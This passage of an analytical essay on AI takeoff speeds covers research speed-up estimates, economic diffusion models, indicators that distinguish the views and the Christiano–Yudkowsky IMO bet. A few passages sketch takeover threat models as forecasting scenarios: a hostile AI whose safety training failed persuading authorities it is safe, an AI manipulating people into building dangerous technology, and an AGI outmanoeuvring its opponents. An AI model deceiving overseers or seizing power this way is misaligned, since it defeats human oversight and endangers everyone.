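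Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods of estimating the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. One multiplied separate gains and gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. Another began with researchers who work 30 times faster but share the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers had estimated how much of their speed they would keep with a tenth of the computing power, and their median answer was 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the greater number of researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave a final speed-up of 26.

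A method based on a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave an estimate of 24. Its agreement with the estimate of 26 is weaker support than it appears, because both include the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from asking eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best.

The estimate of 19 years depends heavily on a guess about how much extra research it takes to go from matching a company's median researcher to matching its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that building an AI as good as the median researcher takes ten years' worth of human research and that matching the best takes five more, which increases total research by a factor of 1.5. They define the superintelligent researcher as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best. Total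 research must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If matching the best researcher had instead taken ten more years, the same reasoning would give 60.

The three gaps with AI add up to about nine months. If every speed-up were only a fifth as large, they would add up to nearly four years, about the length of the interval in Christiano's output test. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, which is later than adding the gaps would give, because the medians of such lopsided estimates don't add. Their 80% range runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so they allow at least a one in ten chance that better software alone would take more than 70 years to produce superintelligence. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch were also more cautious, expecting the first gap to take 0.55 years and the second a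 full year.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. Its replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later, partly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The forecasters have since moved their dates closer again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes Lifland in November 2026 as moving his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, after new evidence of faster progress at the AI company Anthropic.

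### Patel's comparison with mathematics

AI's rapid improvement at mathematics has given the fast view a more recent precedent than the evolution of humans. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI will improve at AI research in the same way. Patel, a podcaster, had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but by November 2026 he expected it to arrive by 2030. He recalls that in 2023 AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

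Patel concedes that AI has progressed most on problems whose answers are easy to check. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, which takes more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the resulting model smarter, even if nobody understands why. An AI that persistently tries combinations of known ideas could therefore be very useful to them. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

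One reader objected that AI research is hard to check because most of the work is turning a vague goal, such as general intelligence, into a score that a system can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, proposes several such scores, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that better training data, which accounts for much recent progress, comes largely from better filtering and better artificial data. Machine learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields.

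A more serious difference is the amount of computation needed to check a result. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a training method works in a large system may take a large training run. The mathematical precedent is therefore better evidence that AI will soon become good at research than that research will speed up by the same amount.

Patel also estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one. In the passage quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he reasons that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and could work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so the ratio would be about 42 for a human who works 40 hours a week and 28 for one who works 60. Patel's figure is somewhat high but of the right order if AI is ten times as fast, though its speed advantage probably varies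 a good deal between tasks. The estimate also leaves out the time experiments take to run, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

His forecast for overall progress is much lower. He expects automated research to fit the progress made between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so this is roughly a sixfold speed-up, compared with the 25-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to the superhuman AI researcher.

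### What the fast view predicts

The wider economy should change little before the jump. Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. So AI could become excellent at AI research while people still do most other work. In the meantime, AI companies might earn a lot without changing world output much.

Proponents of a fast takeoff expect a short interval between automated research and superintelligence, but they disagree about how short. Yudkowsky's timescale of a month or an hour is well below Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate of several months from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. Researchers also disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives a better than 50% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any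 human expert before 2029, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%.

Christiano now takes a very short timetable seriously too. He expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has automated mathematics, according to the introduction to his November 2026 lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026). In an interview quoted by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. World output can't complete a four-year doubling by then at anything like its recent growth rate. If that AI then doubled output within a year, with no complete four-year doubling beforehand, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own test.

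A fast takeoff would also surprise people, according to Astral Codex Ten, because conventional wisdom would still put transformative AI thirty years away when it arrived. That prediction now looks doubtful, since well-known forecasters are publicly warning that transformative AI could come within a year or two. Even if people expect it, a fast takeoff could leave very little time to test systems and correct mistakes.

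The first developer should also gain a large lead. Suppose one company builds a superhuman AI researcher three months before its rival. If research then goes 25 times faster, the company will make about six years of human-pace progress in those three months. The rival speeds up too and may stay only three months behind, but the two companies' systems could differ enormously in ability. Astral Codex Ten concludes that one developer could then control the outcome. This assumes the developer can control its AI and keep it secret, and Christiano doubts both. He thinks people would quite likely lose control of AI at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that someone would probably leak or steal a very powerful system that a company held back for safety reasons.

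## The case that the economy changes gradually even if AI does not

Proponents of slow and fast takeoff mostly agree that very capable AI would make the world economy grow many times faster. Many economists doubt this, or expect it to take decades, even if AI keeps improving quickly.

Economists are "far from a consensus" on the size of the effect, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) cites two estimates of AI's contribution over the coming decade to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that doesn't come from more workers or equipment. Daron Acemoglu put it at less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and arrived at 0.7. By comparison, a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would require annual economic growth to rise by about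 16 percentage points, from 3% to 19%.

### From capability to use

The best-known version of the gradual-diffusion view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades.

In their account, a new capability has to pass through four stages before it changes the economy. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws then adapt. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that the earlier stages also depend on the later ones, because developers need feedback from real use to make further progress. This makes it unlikely that a superintelligence would emerge from one isolated laboratory, as it does in *AI 2027*.

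The last stage often requires many people to act together, so more capable AI alone can't speed it up. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

In September 2025 they also warned against confusing deployment, which gives people access to a tool, with diffusion, which requires them to change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which shows that a barrier can fall quickly, but rebuilding a hospital's procedures around AI would take much longer.

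Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would change their conclusion, because an AI can't remove obstacles outside itself by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. Their argument is strongest where the law or other organisations control the next step, and weaker for AI research, where one company can invent a method, build a tool with it and reorganise its own staff around it.

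### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines (Roots of Progress, *Big tech transitions are slow*, 2024). The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised productivity only after 1830. The IMF (2025) attributes the delay to the small size of the industries that first used steam and the time it took to move workers into factories.

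Electricity spread faster, but still slowly. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach half, according to Paul David's research, summarised in Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Many owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory to suit the work. David linked these smaller motors to a rise of five percentage points in productivity growth between 1919 and 1929, so manufacturing changed abruptly, though late.

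Reorganising can also make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the firm is building something valuable. If the redesign later lets the 100 workers produce a total of 120 units a year, measured productivity jumps by a third. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the stagnation or decline may be prolonged.

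The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening. Weak productivity growth could mean that large gains are on the way or that AI doesn't help much. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) concludes that the research hasn't yet settled which explanation is right.

### Spending shifts to what AI doesn't improve

Even if every firm adopted AI immediately, growth could slow as the improved industries became a smaller part of the economy. Suppose 100 workers divide equally between making goods and caring for people, each produces one unit a year, and consumers always want equal amounts of both. At first, they get 50 units of each. If AI makes manufacturing ten times as productive, about 9 workers can make the goods and 91 can provide care, so consumers get 91 units of each, an increase of 82%. A second tenfold improvement frees only about 8 more workers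 and raises output by 9%. By then, care accounts for 99% of spending, up from half.

Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Charles Jones (2025) summarises it by saying that growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve. His main precedent is computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his estimate that a desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American income per person still grew about 2% a year on average, as it had since 1870.

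Dourado argues in *Heretical thoughts on AI* that several large sectors of the economy face obstacles that better computing doesn't address, such as land-use rules, barriers to energy and transport projects, and the cost of clinical trials. He expects stagnation to continue, however good AI becomes, unless people do the political work of removing these obstacles.

### Weak links

The same problem arises within a single job or production process, where a step that AI can't speed up becomes a weak link. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix at lightning speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, then:

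speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI speeds up eight hours of that work by a factor of 100. Those eight hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other two remain, so the whole job becomes 4.8 times as fast. With infinitely fast AI, the job would still take two hours, so it can be at most five times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (s) | Whole speeds up, k = 10 | Whole speeds up, k = 100 | Whole speeds up, k unlimited |
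|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

Once AI is fast at the tasks it does, taking over more tasks speeds up progress far more than getting faster still. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds the same pattern in a model where researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. In his example, machines already do half of all research tasks and account for a third of spending. Infinitely capable AI could then speed up progress by at most a factor of 4 if it took over a quarter of the tasks people still do, and by at most a factor of 225 if it took over 90% of them.

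He concludes that the effect will vary greatly by field. AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but could help drug development much less, because so much of the work is running experiments. So even with weak links, a few kinds of research could take off very fast while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

### Jones's model of growth

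Jones and Tonetti apply weak links to the whole economy. They first calculate what would happen if AI did some of its work with unlimited productivity and nothing else changed:

output multiplies by (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that currently goes to that work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. If σ were 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single kind of work would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so automating it completely would raise output by less than 1%. Automating all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth.

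The second figure is small partly because in that calculation everyone AI replaces stays idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them just as well, output in the same model would rise by nearly half. Spread over a decade, that would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, well short of explosive growth but enough to more than double the recent pace.

Their full model lets automation spread over time. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This is much like the loop behind the intelligence explosion, except that every task still left to people slows it down. They run the model at two speeds:

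- If machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

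In Jones and Tonetti's extreme case, growth accelerates smoothly, so output would complete a four-year doubling before it first doubled in a single year. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, arriving around the middle of the century.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. At the historical speed of automation, these paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures alone which future to expect.

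The model's historical basis is fragile. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate when machines took them over, a method they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers since 1950. If automation spread half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is also a preliminary draft.

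Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. In his slides, Jones himself predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

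### One use at a time

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years, but he doubts that output will rise as fast as AI improves. He thinks a technology usually does little for an industry until it is useful enough to adopt. Productivity in that use then grows very fast for a short time, until the gain is complete. He cites research that found this pattern in electrification and computerised machinery.

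A self-driving taxi system that needs a driver to watch it saves no wages. A slightly better system that needs no driver saves nearly all of them, but that gain comes only once, and further improvements to its driving add much less.

Smooth progress in AI could therefore produce very uneven growth, depending on how far apart these thresholds are. Suppose each of 50 uses of AI can eventually add 2% to total output. If AI passes two thresholds a year, annual growth will be about 4 percentage points higher for 25 years. If 40 of the thresholds are so close together that AI passes them within two years, output will more than double in that time. AI's rate of improvement could be the same in both cases.

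Smith's argument is a good reason not to infer economic growth from a graph of AI capability, but it is not by itself a reason to expect gradual change. Slow adoption would spread the gains over time, while an intelligence explosion could carry AI past many thresholds in quick succession.

### If machines can do all the work

The limit in the weak-link formula disappears when s reaches 100%. People will also have a strong incentive to get it there, since anyone who automates a task that holds up everything else can expect a large profit. But Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building.

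Capable robots could take over much of this physical work. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cautions that producing enough robots could remain a bottleneck even if robotics improved as quickly as language models. People may also keep some jobs because customers want a person to do them, as in professional sport.

If machines could do all the work, the economy could grow by building more of them. Suppose machines produce output worth 40% of their value each year, their owners spend half of that on more machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 15% a year, and output grows with it, without any new inventions. Today the same investment would bring diminishing returns, because new machines need people to work with them and the number of workers grows slowly.

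Growiec and Prettner think growth in a fully automated economy could rise towards 20–30% a year, the historical pace of growth in computing power. Jones and Tonetti also cite a survey of growth models by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, and work by the research group Epoch AI, whose GATE model links AI investment to automation and growth. They take these as showing that explosive growth is possible once AI automates both production and research. If output grew by 20–30% a year, it would double in under four years, which would satisfy the first half of Christiano's test, but it would never double in one year.

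These models show what could follow from full automation, but not when full automation will happen. Growiec and Prettner also assume there will be enough energy and supporting hardware, the kind of assumption that weak-link economists question. Even so, a slow start is poor evidence that AI will never transform growth, as *AI is not normal technology* argues in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

### How this differs from a slow takeoff

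Christiano expects weaker AI to produce unprecedented growth before the most capable systems arrive. On the gradual-diffusion view, by contrast, AI could do most cognitive work better than people while growth stays within its historical range for another decade or two. Several causes of this delay should be visible. Prices should fall sharply in the industries that AI improves, while those industries remain a small share of spending. Pay should hold up or rise for people who do the remaining tasks. Jones's example is radiologists, who are now more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training them.

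More capable models are weak evidence against the view that the economy will change gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. A much shorter delay between a new capability and the reorganisation of work around it would be stronger evidence against it. Thompson finds that average GDP growth and low unemployment three and a half years after ChatGPT's release fit their account, but both figures would also look normal before growth jumped in a fast takeoff. A year of 10% growth caused by AI would be much more informative, since growth in Jones and Tonetti's historical projection is still only 2.5% in 2075.

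## Observations on which the predictions differ

Most indicators, like ordinary economic growth, fit more than one of the three views. The last column of the table shows which views each indicator can't distinguish.

| Indicator | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Gradual diffusion | Views that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | Grows at about its usual rate, then jumps | Grows at about its usual rate for another decade or two | Fast and gradual, until the jump |
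| Yearly AI revenue before explosive growth | Reaches tens of trillions of dollars | Stays well below that | Rises over decades, with no explosive growth afterwards | Fast and gradual; all three while revenue is below about $1 trillion |
| Leading developer's margin over the next | Small | Very large once AI automates AI research | Small | Slow and gradual |
| Gap between internal and public models | Some months | Widens as developers keep their best models for research | Some months | Slow and gradual |
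| Speed of AI research | Rises over several years | Rises many times over within months | Could rise at either pace, with little effect on the economy | Gradual with either of the others |
| Spacing between fields | A few years from first to last | About a year or less, once AI has automated AI research | Decades | Slow and gradual, for the first few years |

The row on internal models is an inference from the arguments for each view, not a published forecast. Developers that face close competition or need user feedback have good reason to release their best models quickly. But if a model greatly speeds up research, a company may gain more by keeping it for internal use than by releasing it.

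However, a gap of some months is normal. In a July 2025 post reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that people at leading AI companies usually know what the best systems can do "months before anyone else". Only a growing gap would favour the fast view, and even that could have another cause, such as a company holding back a model it considers dangerous.

The leading developer's margin here means its lead in ability, which can grow even if its lead in months doesn't. Astral Codex Ten argues that a careful developer with a large lead could handle safety without lobbying governments, whereas in a slow takeoff, influence over government and corporate policy matters more.

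The time between changes in different fields distinguishes the gradual view from the other two better than it distinguishes those two from each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Few industries could reorganise in that time, though some people had called this kind of takeoff slow.

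### Output as a late indicator

World output is the best-known indicator because Christiano's test uses it. Kokotajlo argues that it tracks the wrong thing. He is most concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two would coincide only if the abilities needed for each arrived together and took a similar amount of time to have their effects.

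He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. Automating many jobs requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, whereas a single system costing $1 million a day might be enough to control a political faction. Faster growth also requires companies to design new products, test them and build factories. That could take longer than seizing power, which Cortés did in Mexico in two years.

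A hostile AI might not need to seize power at first. If its safety training had failed, it could persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as many respected people would probably be saying already. Alternatively, rival governments might keep their best AI off the market, so that output grew normally while military power shifted.

Output figures could also fail to reflect the decisive events at all. One reader pointed out, and Kokotajlo agreed, that an AI could manipulate people into building dangerous technology without paying them, which would leave no transactions to count.

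Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't begin to grow much faster until around 1850. Another reader objected that Europe itself was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate, if sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas common estimates are closer to 50 times. Kokotajlo conceded that this weakened his precedent. The objection also suggests watching output in the most advanced countries, where an acceleration would show up before it changed the world total.

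Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first. He told Kokotajlo, who was not convinced, that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better versions exist.

Instead of output, he would judge takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. A takeoff is slower to the extent that:

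- smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one;
- the most important AI systems differ from one another, rather than being copies of one model;
- many people are alarmed about the risks;
- several projects are close to the frontier;
- the world is already changing in strange and important ways.

These conditions and the output test can classify the same takeoff in opposite ways. Suppose profitable AI products have alarmed everyone and several companies are competing closely, but it takes years to deploy new technology. Growth might then jump from 3% to 300% without passing through 30%, which is slow by Kokotajlo's criteria and fast by Christiano's. In the reverse case, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and suddenly builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is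 so expensive that the economy accelerates only gradually.

Kokotajlo's list is closer to what people worried about AI want to know, but it is much harder to score, as he admits.

GDP growth is one test with a date. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* notes that *AI 2027* has GDP "ballooning" by the end of 2027, and reasons that signs of this should appear by the end of 2026. It predicts that real US GDP in the third quarter of 2026 will be at most 3.5% higher than a year earlier. Outside the recovery from Covid-19, the growth rate had stayed between 1.4% and 3.4% for a decade. Even if this prediction is right, a takeoff could still be fairly close, because a small sector can grow very fast for years without noticeably changing total output.

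### How a small sector stays hidden

Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and triples every year, while the rest of the economy stays the same size.

| Year | AI output, as % of starting world output | AI's share of current output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 7.5% | 5.3% |
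| 5 | 24.3 | 20% | 15% |
| 6 | 72.9 | 42% | 39% |
| 7 | 218.7 | 69% | 84% |
| 8 | 656.1 | 87% | 137% |

If AI starts at 0.1% of economic output and triples each year while the rest of the economy stays flat, it adds less than two percentage points to annual growth for the first three years, which an ordinary business cycle could hide. By the fifth year, growth is 15%, although the AI sector is still growing at the same rate. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, total growth would be 0.9% in the first year, 9% in the second and 82% in the third.

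In the table, output first doubles within a calendar year in year 8, after roughly tripling over the previous four years, so this is a slow takeoff. But if any twelve-month period counts, the first one-year doubling begins a little over six years from the start. Output has grown by a factor of only 1.98 over the four years before that, just short of doubling, so the same path is narrowly a fast takeoff. Near the dividing line, one can infer very little about what living through a takeoff would be like from whether it is classified as slow or fast.

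In a reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a commenter who is evidently Christiano expects many real cases to fall near that line. He raises his probability of a fast takeoff, as judged by the output test, from 30% to 40–50%, but assigns almost all of this to cases close to the line. The simple sum in the table leaves out several things that would slow takeoff down. People and AI may produce more together than separately, and computers and other equipment would be harder to multiply than AI workers. Investment in AI may also stop growing so fast.

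Other omissions have the opposite effect. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might, so AI progress could accelerate when AI does as much work as millions of people, long before it matches the billions in the whole economy. Whether this counts as a fast takeoff may depend on how highly one values AI research compared with other mental work.

### Which goods count

Measured output also depends on the basket of goods that statisticians use to adjust for prices. Suppose AI makes half of a $100 basket ten times cheaper and the price of the other half doesn't change. The basket now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. Even if AI made the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the same income would buy just under twice as much, because the other half would still cost $50.

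A different method could produce a very different figure. Suppose people still spend half their money on the goods that became cheaper, buying far more of them, and statisticians keep updating the weight of each group of goods to match its share of spending as prices fall. Real output would then rise about threefold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Christiano's test depends only on whether output doubled, but even that can depend on the method.

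### AI revenue before explosive growth

AI revenue avoids some of these problems because it can rise visibly while AI is still a tiny part of the economy. Christiano proposes asking how large that revenue gets before explosive growth begins. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year by then, so full automation looks like a continuation of an existing trend. On the fast view they earn less, but it is unclear how much less. Christiano suggests a range from $10 million, if ten people in a basement make the breakthrough, to $10 trillion.

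That range covers six powers of ten. Suppose that, on the fast view, the jump is equally likely to come in each of them. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a jump, a third of the range is ruled out. That outcome had a probability of two thirds on the fast view and was almost certain on the slow view, so the odds shift towards the slow view by a factor of 1.5. Someone who initially gave the slow view a 50% probability would now give it 60%, rising to 75% if revenue reached $100 billion without a jump and 86% if it reached $1 trillion.

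One critic objected that proponents of a fast takeoff had never made this prediction. The critic argued that nobody sensible would have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. The critic compared a belief in fast takeoff to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict how quickly a radioactive substance decays. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also believe that weaker systems won't transform the world first. He said this implies some ceiling on those systems' revenue, and asked what it was.

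The first few billion dollars of AI revenue were weak evidence, as the critic argues, and Christiano is right that there must be a ceiling. Revenue should therefore become most informative once it reaches trillions of dollars, since some fast scenarios also predict rapid growth below that level. An *AI 2027* forecaster wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that AI revenue was ahead of the scenario's predictions.

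Very high AI revenue before the jump supports the slow view, but rapid revenue growth leaves less time for a slow takeoff to unfold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing roughly 4.1-fold a year. If AI output grew at that rate in the simple model above, total output would rise by only about half in the four years before it first doubled in a single year, which would be a fast takeoff.

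Revenue also excludes AI that developers use themselves. If a developer used most of its systems for its own research, its sales might barely change during the most important events. Christiano suggests that the cost of AI may be a more reliable measure, since it depends less on whether transactions happen within a company or between companies.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find an earlier test of their disagreement. Yudkowsky named several outcomes he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of automation-driven growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet against this before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

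Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best high school students, as the subject of a bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or higher. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

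In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Neither system solved the sixth problem, the hardest that year. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. Christiano acknowledged that the prediction had come true.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so on this evidence alone someone who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1. Christiano thought observers could reasonably change their minds less than this, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

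The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano's case for a slow takeoff concerns valuable technologies in crowded fields, and he noted that automated theorem proving had attracted little investment, had little economic value and offered almost no trend to extrapolate. The bet therefore barely tested his case. He did write beforehand, however, that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling.

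He later wrote on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds rather than at any new AI. He blamed the mistake on a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. But he said progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

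The contest was also an unusually poor measure of progress that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the five solved problems had difficulty ratings between 5 and 25, while the sixth was rated 50. In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI concludes that the new systems were more reliable, since they wrote five complete proofs with one submission each, but that the contest gave them little chance to show new abilities.

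The medal bears more clearly on when powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives early, there is less time for the world economy to double over four years beforehand. Kokotajlo has pointed out that if human-level AI arrives in 2030, Christiano's view implies that the world economy should double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029.

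## Whether automated AI research can keep speeding itself up

Handing AI research over to AI would speed it up, but possibly only once. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner, even though the remaining improvements get harder to find. Most recent arguments for a fast takeoff rely on a growth model that includes both effects. In this model, progress keeps accelerating if the returns to research, or r, are above 1. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

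### The growth model

The model adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant, and λ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

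Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort.

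Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β set to 1 and r at 1.2, that is 0.87 times as long. These shrinking times add up to a finite total, so in the model unlimited doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows. The table assumes that β is 1 and the first doubling takes three months:

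| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the first two years |
|---|---|---|---|
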